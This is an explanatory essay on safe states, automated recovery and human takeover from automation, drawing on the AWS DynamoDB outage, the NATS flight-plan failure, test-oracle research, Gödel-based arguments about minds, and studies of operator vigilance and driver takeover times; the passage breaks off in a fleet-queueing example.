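Load shedding keeps an overloaded service partly working until engineers can deal with the cause. Spacecraft designers take this idea further with a safe state, a reduced mode in which a system does little, avoids harm and waits for instructions. When a spacecraft's software detects a problem it cannot resolve, it typically stops the planned sequence of commands, switches off instruments, turns the solar panels towards the Sun and listens for a signal from Earth. The software can do all this without diagnosing the problem. The designers expect people to take over, so they make sure that the spacecraft will have power and a radio link, and that people will have enough time to respond.

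NASA's New Horizons probe entered its safe state on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. Compressing images while storing the commands for the flyby had overloaded its main computer. The backup computer took over and contacted Earth. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, so engineers waited about nine hours for a response to any message. They had the probe back at its scientific work by 7 July.

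For the days around the flyby, the engineers had programmed the probe to respond to a fault by trying to correct the problem and rejoin the planned sequence instead of waiting for instructions. If it had waited during the closest approach, it would have passed Pluto before a reply could arrive.

A safe state is therefore useful only if the system can remain in it for longer than people need to notice the problem, diagnose it and respond:

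| System | Reduced mode | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice with quantity 0 | Dead-letter queue | Days, until the customer needs the invoice |
| Email during an outage | Messages wait and the system retries them | 24 to 48 hours |
| Spacecraft between planets | Safe mode | Often weeks |
| Car on a motorway | Stop at the roadside | Hours on a hard shoulder, perhaps seconds in a live lane |
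| Rocket just after launch | None | – |

The means of reaching the safe state must also keep working during a fault. The Mars rover Spirit should have been able to sleep at night and wait for help, but its resets kept it awake and used up power that would have given the engineers more time.

Some systems can't stop safely. A pacemaker that switches itself off may kill the patient, so many models respond to an internal fault by pacing the heart at a fixed rate. An airliner has to keep flying until it lands, so when its autopilot disconnects, the pilots on board must take over, and they may have only seconds to understand what has happened.

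## What a person contributes to a recovery

Pilots who take over from an autopilot have to keep the aircraft flying, whereas on the night of 19 October 2025 engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had to find out why software that normally recovers by itself had stopped doing so.

### Two workers and an old plan

DynamoDB is a database service that many of AWS's customers and other AWS services depend on. Programs find it by looking up its name in the DNS, the Internet's address book, which returns a list of addresses of load balancers, machines that spread requests across servers. These addresses change constantly as machines fail or are added, so AWS updates the list automatically.

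AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two parts of this automation. A Planner regularly creates a plan that lists the load balancers for each endpoint (a name that programs can connect to). Three Enactors run independently in separate groups of data centres, and each writes the latest plan into the DNS records. If one Enactor fails, the others can continue.

The outage began with two of these Enactors, here called A and B. The plan numbers are invented.

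1. A picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in place, and starts working through the endpoints. It makes this check only once.
2. A runs into unusually long delays and has to retry several endpoints. Meanwhile the Planner produces many newer plans.
3. B picks up plan 140 and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
4. B starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
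5. At the same time, A reaches DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and writes plan 100 over plan 140. A's check is out of date by now, so it doesn't prevent this.
6. B's clean-up deletes plan 100 because of its age. All the addresses for that endpoint disappear with it.
7. The plan in use no longer exists, and this inconsistent state prevents every Enactor from applying further plans.

Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. Checking once is safe if applying a plan takes seconds, and deleting old plans is safe if no Enactor falls far behind. The spare Enactors made the system more robust against crashes, but this fault could not have occurred with only one Enactor.

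The unlucky timing was brief, but the stored state it left behind persisted. AWS had three Enactors that kept trying, meant for this sort of emergency, and that state blocked all of them.

### What the operators did

Because of the empty record, programs could not connect to DynamoDB in northern Virginia. These programs included other AWS services, such as EC2, which rents out virtual machines. A management program in EC2 holds a lease on each physical server and has to check in with the server every few minutes to keep the lease. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so they failed and leases began to expire.

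When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew the leases across the whole fleet. This took so long that leases timed out before it finished, and the program queued more attempts. This was a metastable failure, similar to a retry storm. AWS writes that the situation had "no established operational recovery procedure".

Both repairs fit the four steps of a recovery (times are Pacific):

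| Step | Empty DNS record | Expired leases |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 23:48: connections fail, and engineers start work at once | 02:25: DynamoDB is back, but new virtual machines still fail to start |
| Diagnose | By 00:38: engineers trace the failures to DynamoDB's DNS records | Engineers find that renewals take longer than the leases last |
| Decide | Reconnect some internal services early | Limit new requests so that renewals can finish |
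| Act | By 01:15: temporary fixes work; by 02:25: all records are back | From 04:14: restart selected machines; by 05:28: all leases are back |

Engineers took 50 minutes to diagnose the empty record and another 1 hour 47 minutes to restore it. The work was difficult partly because the outage had also broken some of their tools, which the temporary fixes repaired.

The engineers didn't need a complete diagnosis to bring the service back, because restoring the DNS record was enough. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes Yan Cui, a cloud specialist, who calls the DNS failure the first symptom and the race condition the root cause. To prevent a recurrence, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition.

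Later that morning, engineers also had to stop an automatic recovery mechanism that was doing harm. New virtual machines were entering service before their network settings arrived, so they failed health checks although nothing was wrong with them. They often passed the next check, so load balancers kept leaving and rejoining DNS. The extra work slowed the checking system, which triggered an automatic failover that took additional healthy capacity out of service. Engineers switched this failover off at 09:36, which resolved the connection errors, and switched it back on at 14:09.

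These repairs may have needed people for any of four reasons. The engineers may have had information that the software lacked, or access to things that it couldn't change. They may have known what the services were for, or had the authority to accept a loss. Some philosophers and scientists would add a fifth reason, that human minds can recognize infinite loops in a way that no program can.

### Missing information and missing access

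AWS's computers already held the information that would have prevented the outage. Enactor A would not have replaced plan 140 if it had rechecked the age of its own plan as part of each write, and the clean-up would not have deleted plan 100 if it had checked whether that plan was in use. AWS's planned corrections are of this kind, so people were needed that night because of how this particular system was designed.

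For the invoice with quantity 0, the missing information may not be on any computer. The delivery note could be on paper in a van, or the clerk might remember the phone call in which the customer cancelled. If the firm scanned its delivery notes and logged its calls, the program could distinguish more of the cases. But it costs money to record everything in case it becomes useful, and designers have to guess what will matter. A clerk can wait until there is a problem and then look for the information needed to solve it.

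A person can also contribute access. The Enactors had permission to change the DNS records, but the inconsistent state blocked them, and the operators were evidently able to bypass the block. Better remote access would have spared staff most of their visits to computers that crashed after CrowdStrike's faulty update.

Sometimes an organisation withholds access on purpose. The invoicing program can move an invoice from one queue to another, but its designers may have barred it from changing a quantity, because a faulty program with that power could falsify thousands of invoices in a minute. The firm then needs a clerk to correct quantities. The restriction may be wise, but the need for a clerk does not show whether the program could make the corrections if it were allowed to.

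### The test-oracle problem

Even a program with all the information and access it could use needs some way to tell which result is correct. Software testers have studied this problem for decades, because a test is useless without a way to judge the output.

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. They compare real oracles with an imaginary one, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer but nobody can know except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct.

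The invoicing firm's check that quantity times unit price equals the total is a simple oracle, and it is neither sound nor complete:

- If a patch changes a mistyped 0 to 1, the invoice shows 1 unit at 120. The check accepts it, although the customer bought 10 units.
- If the 120 is a flat call-out charge, the correct invoice has no unit price. The check cannot accept it.

Some oracles need almost no knowledge of a program's purpose. Barr and colleagues call them implicit, and their main example is a crash, which is nearly always wrong whatever the program is for. Timeouts and watchdog timers rely on similar signs. A person can also often reject a result without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a software-testing consultancy, gives the example of a program that returns 4.2 for the cosine of 72, which must be wrong because cosines lie between −1 and 1.

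A program could easily raise an alarm about an empty DNS record for a busy database. But whether the empty record is an error depends on what AWS wants. If the company had decided to close DynamoDB in Virginia, the record should have been empty.

Implicit oracles help with detecting a problem and much less with deciding what should happen instead. For the second task, something has to supply the right answer. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which large language models write oracles or act as oracles themselves. They sorted them by what one would point to in order to defend a verdict. The table adds what each source could offer for the invoice with quantity 0:

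| Main source of the verdict | Studies | What it offers for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| A description of intended behaviour | 35 | "Total divided by quantity", which has no value here |
| The present code or its tests | 17 | Whatever the program does now |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 | What such invoices usually look like |
| Criteria or a decision from a person | 7 | The clerk's decision |
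| Another program for the same job | 5 | Another firm's rule, or the same gap |
| An earlier version of the program | 2 | What the program did last year |
| Obvious signs such as a crash | 0 | A warning that something is wrong |

In just over half of the studies, the oracle used no specification. This lets it work on undocumented code but leaves little to check a disputed result against. Mughal and Bilal argue that an oracle's source limits how far one should trust its verdict. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure error rates, so a model's guess could still be right more often than a badly written specification.

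### Tests that preserve a fault

An oracle that takes its answers from the current code treats existing faults as correct behaviour. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 sets of changes from three open-source projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and planted small faults that the projects' own tests did not catch. A language model then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version, and the researchers ran each test on both versions.

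Between 8% and 17% of the tests, depending on the project, passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. Most of the others passed on both versions or failed on both.

The set-up partly explains the imbalance. The model revised each test until it passed on the code provided, as existing tools do. The researchers counted tests that still failed after the last attempt, but ordinary tools would discard them, so in normal use no accepted test could have revealed the planted fault. The faults were also artificial. The result still matters for recovery because someone who corrects a fault years later may see a test fail. That person then has to determine whether the code or the test is wrong, while the test suite appears to support the old behaviour. After several later changes to the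 projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-preserving tests still failed when the fault was corrected.

A model can do better if it starts from a description of what the software should do. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote oracles for ten real bugs from business requirements, without access to the code. Their oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program under test. But the researchers wrote those requirements by hand after comparing the faulty and corrected code, so the models relied on descriptions from people who already knew the right behaviour.

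Even with a description, the expected result is the hardest part of a test to get right. *Nexus* (2025) reports a manual analysis of incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano had written from descriptions. On six benchmarks, about 80% to 91% of the errors were in the expected output and the rest were in the input. GPT-4.1-nano is a small and fairly old model, and newer ones probably make far fewer errors of both kinds, but even a better model can't calculate something that the description leaves open.

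According to Barr and colleagues, the last source of information about whether a system's output is correct is a person, who may know about expectations and norms that nobody wrote down. They add that, in purely philosophical terms, one could even count human oracles (people who judge the output) as always correct, because correctness then becomes a human judgment. This claim is too strong for a clerk, who can easily misunderstand what the firm wants, but more plausible for the firm's owner. If the owner decides that cancelled orders carry a fee of 30, an invoice for 30 is right because of that decision.

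The engineers who restored DynamoDB's record needed to know little about its purpose. AWS had already built that purpose into the Planner, which could work out a suitable list of addresses, but the Enactors couldn't install the list. Knowing the purpose mattered more later in the morning, when there wasn't enough capacity for everyone.

### Authority to accept a loss

Many recoveries leave somebody worse off. To restore EC2's management program, AWS's engineers limited incoming requests, so some customers who wanted new virtual machines got an error message. The engineers for Lambda, which runs small programs on demand, slowed background jobs to keep capacity for jobs where a caller was waiting. Engineers also switched off automatic failover for the load balancers for four and a half hours, accepting that a machine with a real fault might stay in service during that time.

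Making these choices takes permission as well as knowledge. A junior engineer might see that refusing requests would end the overload but not be allowed to refuse them. In the invoicing firm, a clerk may be able to write off 20 without asking but have to ask the manager about 120.

A firm can give a program the same kind of permission in advance, so nobody has to be present when the loss occurs. Card companies do this when they let their software refuse suspicious payments, which sometimes embarrasses an honest customer in a shop. Cloudflare's choice between failing open and failing closed is another example. But the permission has to come from somebody who is entitled to give it and who remains answerable for the result. Programming the invoicing program so that it can write off 10,000 does not authorize it to do so.

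### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The fifth reason, unlike the first four, requires something mysterious about human thought. Its best-known version starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 and concludes that a mind can do something no machine can.

The theorem concerns formal systems, which derive statements from fixed axioms by fixed rules. For any such system that can do simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a formula that amounts to "this formula is not provable in the system". If the system proved the formula, it would prove something false. So if the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, the formula is unprovable and therefore true.

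In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) applied Gödel's incompleteness theorem to machines. He argued that because a machine follows definite rules, a formal system can represent everything it can prove. That system has a Gödel formula, which the machine cannot prove but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see is true. Lucas concluded that no machine is a complete model of the mind.

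One obvious reply, adding the formula to the machine as an axiom, creates a different machine with a different Gödel formula. Giving the machine a procedure for adding such formulas endlessly has the same result. Lucas describes a game in which his opponent names a machine and Lucas finds something it cannot prove. He claims only that minds are different from machines, not that they are better overall.

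A more serious problem is that the argument requires the system to be consistent. A person can prove only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel formula is true, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the formula is true, the person needs to know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they can't prove theirs either. Lucas replies, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, that people do contradict themselves, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them. This reasonably describes careful people, but it doesn't establish that what remains after the corrections is free of contradictions.

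The physicist Roger Penrose tried to avoid the problem with a new version of the argument in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F together with the statement that I am F. So I can see that the Gödel formula of this larger system is true. But the larger system can't prove that formula, although by assumption it captures my reasoning. This is a contradiction, so no such F exists.

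The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the weakest step in Penrose's argument is the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, points to a proof of the four-colour theorem that Alfred Kempe published in 1879. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the error. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument needs only the truths they regard as unassailable. But he doesn't give a clear way to recognise those truths, and Kempe's proof presumably seemed secure in 1885. Krajewski (2020) concludes that Gödel's theorems alone do not refute the view that the mind is a machine, and that Penrose relies on an unstated extra premise.

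Another objection, from Paul Benacerraf, is that if the mind is a machine, its rules may be too complicated for anyone ever to write down its Gödel formula. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert. Gödel himself concluded only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve.

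Even if Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem succeeded, it would not show that people are better at recognising endless loops. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on his earlier paper, Lucas (2003) explains why he didn't base the argument on Turing's proof that no program can decide halting in every case. Gödel's theorem provides a formula that a person can recognise as true, while Turing's theorem shows only that a computer cannot do something, which doesn't imply that a mind can.

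### Whether people can decide halting

In Mind Matters' *Human Ingenuity vs. the Computer’s Halting Problem*, the computer engineer Eric Holloway tries to argue from halting that programmers may have an ability no algorithm can reproduce. They routinely write complicated programs that must finish, although it is very hard to prove formally that even simple programs do.

Programmers can usually write loops that end without having to decide whether an arbitrary program halts, because they choose what they write and mostly use loops that count to a limit or reach the end of a list. They still make mistakes, as the programmer who wrote the Zune's date routine did.

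Holloway accepts that people can't decide every case. One could even apply Turing's construction to him by writing a program that waits for his prediction and then does the opposite. He correctly replies that this doesn't prove he is a computer, since an imaginary device with a table of answers for all ordinary programs would fail on a similar puzzle. His reply leaves open the possibility that people can decide cases that no algorithm can, but nobody has shown that they can.

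The Collatz loop halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n by 3n + 1. It is a good test because it has only a few lines and anyone can understand it. Starting from 27, n goes to 82, 41, 124 and 62. After 77 passes it reaches 9,232, and a person watching the screen might well conclude that it will grow for ever. After another 34 passes it reaches 1 and the loop ends.

The Collatz loop halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops when it reaches 1. You can run the loop to check that it ends for 27, but nobody knows whether it ends for every positive whole number. If people could generally tell whether loops end, they should have been able to settle this one easily.

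### The jet bridge in Madrid

Neuroscientist Anil Seth opens an essay for Big Think, also available from Freethink as *Why AI gets stuck in infinite loops — but conscious minds don’t*, with his plane's arrival in Madrid. An AI system operated the jet bridge, the movable corridor between aircraft and terminal. The bridge repeatedly approached the plane, failed to connect and withdrew. Then a worker came, saw the problem at once and solved it.

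Seth suggests that the failure may reflect a permanent limit of AI. A monitor could detect when the bridge is failing, but the monitor will also fail some day, so it needs a monitor of its own. Catching every failure would therefore require an infinite stack of monitors.

Seth argues that people don't escape loops with such a stack, since most of us can manage only about three levels of knowing that we know something. He thinks the difference lies in time. An algorithm remains the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between two of its steps. A living body has to keep using energy to avoid decay, so it can't stay outside time in this way. The constant pressure to stay alive determines what is relevant to the creature and pushes it to try something else. Seth links this to consciousness, in which feelings that bear on survival guide what we do.

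He calls the link between consciousness and this kind of intelligence a hypothesis, and allows that stacked monitors might be enough for a satisfactory jet bridge. He writes that people "almost always" find a way through, with exceptions that include addiction, obsessive-compulsive disorder and repeated actions after frontal lobe damage. He believes these cases support his argument because they involve disturbances of normal brain function.

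The worker in Madrid could see the plane from a different angle, probably had manual controls, knew that the passengers wanted to get off, and had permission to move the bridge. Any of these advantages could explain the rescue, and a program might have been given several of them, so the case doesn't show that the worker used a special ability.

The regress of monitors is also less damaging than it looks. The bridge could count its attempts and, after five failures, stop and call a worker. The counter doesn't need a model of the bridge, and it ends the loop without any prediction of whether a sixth attempt would succeed. It will sometimes stop a bridge that was about to connect, which is the usual drawback of a timeout. The counter can break too, but several independent safeguards will rarely all miss the same failure. Some risk remains, as it would with a human supervisor.

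People use timeouts of the same kind. For more than two thousand years, mathematicians and amateurs tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposed solutions. Nobody knew then that the task was impossible, which Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882. Amateurs continued to send in solutions even after the proof.

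This also suggests that Seth's list of exceptions is too short. Healthy people type a rejected password a fourth time or keep pressing the button of a broken lift. They usually stop because they get tired or somebody interrupts them. As Seth acknowledges, real computers also exist in time, and the frozen Zunes left their loop when their batteries ran out.

Seth's argument is stronger on what happens after the loop ends. A counter can stop the bridge, but it can't work out how to get the passengers off the plane, which may require noticing something nobody listed in advance, such as a suitcase under a wheel. Seth connects this with the frame problem, the difficulty of making a machine attend to what is relevant without having it consider everything that isn't. Living creatures are often very good at picking out what is relevant. That they are good at it because they are alive and conscious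 is a separate claim, and his essay offers no experiment to distinguish it from the view that they simply have richer senses and more experience.

AWS's engineers did not understand their loop immediately either. They needed almost two hours and several unsuccessful attempts before they began the restarts that worked. Their advantage over the management program was that they could try different things instead of repeating the same one.

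### Which contributions depend on the design

Better designs can reduce the need for a person's information and access. For example, AWS can add a check to its Enactors, and an airport can fit another camera to a jet bridge. Designers will always miss some gaps, but they can close any particular one. There is no good evidence that people have the special ability, and a recovery doesn't require it. An operator only has to end a loop, which is easier than deciding whether it would have ended on its own.

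Purpose and authority don't depend on the design in the same way. The designers can write down what the system is for and which losses its owner will accept, and a program can then act on those instructions when nobody is available. A capable program might also infer a great deal from past decisions. But the purpose it records or infers is somebody else's, and the program can be wrong about it.

If the firm has never considered whether to charge for cancellations, its records won't contain the right invoice for the customer who cancelled the order for 120. A program could charge a fee of 30, and the customer might pay it. But the owner could later object that the firm doesn't treat its customers like that, and the program would have no better information with which to dispute this.

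## How well people take over from automation

NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK, had engineers on site when its flight-plan software shut down on 28 August 2023. They had the authority to repair it and could call the manufacturer for help. The repair still took almost six hours, although the manufacturer found the decisive step within 19 minutes of being called.

### One valid flight plan

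Before a flight, the airline files a plan that lists waypoints, which are named points along the route. Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, converts the plan to a standard format, adds more waypoints and sends it to the countries concerned. In the UK, a program called FPRSA-R finds the part of the route in UK airspace and extracts it for controllers.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by an independent panel, describes what happened at 08:32 to the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris:

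1. The program looked for the point where the route enters UK airspace and found a waypoint called APSOV.
2. It then looked for the exit point. The first two candidates were waypoints that Eurocontrol had added. The program accepted only waypoints from the airline's original plan, so it rejected both.
3. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, so the program accepted it. But in that plan DVL stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code.
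4. The route now appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The program raised a critical exception and disconnected itself, so that no corrupt data could reach the controllers.
5. The backup, which ran the same software on separate hardware, took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too.

All this took about 20 seconds. The plan complied with international rules, and the program had processed more than 15 million others since 2018, none of which had this combination. NATS had described how to handle duplicate waypoints, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed the condition when it wrote the code.

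In June 2024, NATS discovered that the 2018 version of the software had a separate check that would have passed this plan to staff and continued with the other plans. The manufacturer left the check out when it rewrote the software in 2021. NATS could not have noticed the omission because it had never known about the check.

Without the program, staff typed in about 60 plans an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 usually processed in busy periods. The controllers' system held data for the next four hours of flights, but the data became less accurate as flights changed. NATS therefore restricted traffic from 11:00. There were no safety incidents, but the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others. The panel estimated the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

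### Five hours and 55 minutes

The times below come from the panel's timeline and from NATS's own investigation, which reconstructed the engineers' work hour by hour. The last column combines findings from both with some inference.

| Time | Step | Duration | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:32–09:06 | On-site engineers check the system and restart the software | 34 min | An earlier call to a specialist |
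| 09:06–10:12 | The on-call specialist helps from home | 1 h 6 min | Remote access that allowed a full restart |
| 10:12–11:47 | The specialist drives to the site through heavy traffic | 1 h 35 min | A specialist on site, or calls to other experts during the drive |
| 11:47–12:39 | Full restarts fail, and a design expert studies the logs | 52 min | Involving the design expert earlier |
| 12:39–12:58 | The manufacturer finds a way to isolate the plan | 19 min | – |
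| 12:58–14:27 | Engineers restore and test the system | 1 h 29 min | A login that worked on both servers |

The restarts could not have worked, because the separate message system that sent plans to FPRSA-R deleted each one only after FPRSA-R acknowledged it. FPRSA-R disconnected before it could acknowledge the bad plan, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue and was sent again whenever the two systems reconnected. This is the same loop as in the example of the invoice with quantity 0, with no limit on the number of attempts.

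The staff had set up a "pause queue" for new messages and believed that nothing was reaching FPRSA-R, so they ruled out a single bad flight plan and searched for a more complicated fault inside the program. The manufacturer had built both systems and knew how they interacted. Its engineers saw from the logs that one message kept arriving and told NATS to move the waiting messages into a separate queue, though they did not yet know why that message caused an exception.

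The login problem seems to have come after this breakthrough. FPRSA-R was back in use after a 26-minute delay, partly because engineers had started a server that lacked the password database and so could not verify the specialist's correct password.

NATS estimates that it would probably have had a solution by 11:23 if the specialist had not needed to drive in. If recovery had then gone at the same pace, automatic processing would have returned shortly before 13:00, the time when NATS cut departures to their lowest level, 30 an hour. Phoning the manufacturer during the drive could have saved about as much time with very little effort. People suggested calling in more expertise, but the team stayed focused on the technical details and acted on the suggestion later. The team followed an escalation procedure that went through the levels of support in order, and no single person was in charge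 of the whole incident.

Always keeping a specialist on site would have required 102 more engineers, at £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The extra engineers would pay for themselves if they prevented one such failure every four to nine years. But the drive took only 95 of the 355 minutes, so a specialist on site would not have prevented all of the cost. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel recommended matching cover to air traffic, because NATS had based its rosters on planned maintenance instead.

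The panel also thought that the system should have set the bad plan aside. NATS objected that the software could not tell whether one plan or many were affected, and the manufacturer pointed out that later messages may amend a plan, so losing the first message could corrupt the others. These are good reasons not to delete a plan, but weaker reasons to send it to the backup just after it has disabled the main system. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the designers should have ruled this out.

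### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants, described why takeovers from automation go badly. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can, and leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators then have to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and both jobs are harder than they sound.

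Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching the automation, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and will probably have to take over when something has already gone wrong with the process. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often.

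An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for it, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. She also warned that later generations of operators would lack the experience of running a plant by hand, which the first automated plants relied on.

NATS's failure supports only part of this account. FPRSA-R had run for almost five years without causing delays, so its engineers had little practice with serious failures, and the design expert had never seen the error message. But they had never known in enough detail how the two systems interacted, which is a problem of documentation and training more than of fading skill.

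Tests of airline pilots suggest that different skills fade at different rates. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their hand-flying was mostly sound, even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Recovery depends on diagnosing the problem at least as much as on flying by hand.

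### Watching for rare failures

Bainbridge claims that nobody can keep watching a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She bases this on Norman Mackworth's experiments from the 1940s, which he designed with radar operators in mind. Volunteers watched a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, one a second, and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. There were 12 double steps in each half-hour of a two-hour session. The volunteers missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each later half-hour.

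"Impossible" is therefore too strong, since the volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters. But they had something to detect every two or three minutes, while a supervisor of good automation might wait months for anything to detect.

People watch automation less closely once they have found it reliable. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers were supposed to catch the faults it sometimes missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the missed faults. People with other work to do had evidently stopped checking a system that seemed predictable.

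People who lose track of what an automated system is doing are said to be "out of the loop". Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect of this in 1995 by giving people an expert system that helped with navigation decisions, and then letting it fail. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide by themselves than those who had worked manually. They had noticed the same facts but understood their meaning less well.

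### How fast drivers take over

Cars provide the most measurements, because some can drive themselves for a while and then ask the driver to resume. Takeover time usually runs from that request, or from a critical event, to the driver's first real response. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 such studies, comparing conditions within each study and results across studies. The data contain 519 mean takeover times, according to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which used them to train a prediction model.

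*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* found that drivers tended to take over faster when the situation was more urgent, when they were not using a handheld device or doing a visual task such as reading, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request. Age had no consistent effect.

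*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports that drivers' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car covers 83 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 600 metres in 19.79 seconds.

Each of these figures is an average over a group of drivers, so some individuals took much longer. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions come from such outliers. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. If a fleet makes 100,000 takeover requests a day and 99% of drivers respond within ten seconds, 1,000 responses a day will still miss a ten-second limit.

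A fast takeover may still be a bad one. Drivers take over faster when the situation is urgent, perhaps because they grab the wheel before they have understood what is happening. The meta-analysis measured only takeover time, not how well people drove afterwards. Many of the studies used simulators, and takeover times in real cars can be substantially different.

### What helps

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she thought training should teach general strategies. Otherwise an organisation trains people to follow instructions and then relies on them to improvise when no instructions apply. NATS likewise concluded that its staff lacked guiding principles for situations that no procedure covered.

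Practice with failures has a measurable but limited effect. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automatic diagnostic aid. Students who encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis after training, about a fifth of all the students followed it, and practice with failures did not clearly prevent this.

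Better displays and alarms can greatly reduce how much people have to watch the automation. The driving studies support using takeover requests that drivers can hear or feel, and *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* lists silent failures, in which the automation stops working without warning, among the factors that affect takeover time. Bainbridge adds that good automation can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large to control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". FPRSA-R did fail obviously, but its first log entry showed little more than that a problem had occurred and when. A message that identified the flight plan might well have saved most of the time lost that morning.

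Adaptive task sharing moves work between person and machine as conditions change. In 1996, Parasuraman's group tried a simple form in which volunteers took over the gauge-watching for ten minutes midway through a session and then handed it back. Afterwards they detected more of the automation's failures than volunteers who had never taken over. The drawback is that people do the job for those ten minutes, and designers often automated it because people made more mistakes than the machine.

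In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people performed worse when the automation failed. Their performance suffered most when the automation moved from presenting information to choosing actions. This trade-off seems impossible to avoid entirely.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) raises a different objection to the usual remedies of training, procedures and better design. They all treat variation in how people work as a problem to control, although few of them would work if people did not adapt them to circumstances. At NATS, staff followed the escalation procedure correctly, but it would have helped if they had been more willing to depart from it. However, procedures also prevent bad improvisation, a benefit that is hard to count because it leaves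 no incident to investigate.

### How many people a fleet needs

Even well-trained people can handle only a limited number of problems at once. The average number of busy staff equals the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each request takes.

NATS's manual fallback illustrates the formula. Seven terminals handled about 60 plans an hour, or one plan every seven minutes per terminal. At that rate, NATS would need about 93 terminals to handle 800 an hour. The bottleneck may instead have been the incoming data, which all came out of a single printer and had to be translated between formats by hand. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more people on its rosters to reach 80% of the automatic rate, and feared that they would make more errors.

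In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 driverless cars, each car asks a remote assistant for help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute on average. That makes 8.3 requests a minute, so 8.3 assistants are busy on average. Nine would be enough if requests arrived evenly and each took exactly a minute. With random arrivals and variable handling times, a standard queueing formula predicts that about 76% of requests would have to wait, and the average delay across all requests would be 68 seconds. With 12 assistants, 18% would wait, and the average delay would fall to three seconds.

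Suppose a power cut now darkens the traffic lights, and every moving car asks for help once every ten minutes:

1. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, they would send 100 requests a minute and need 100 assistants.
2. The 12 assistants can answer only 12 a minute, so a queue forms. Cars in the queue stand still and send no further requests.
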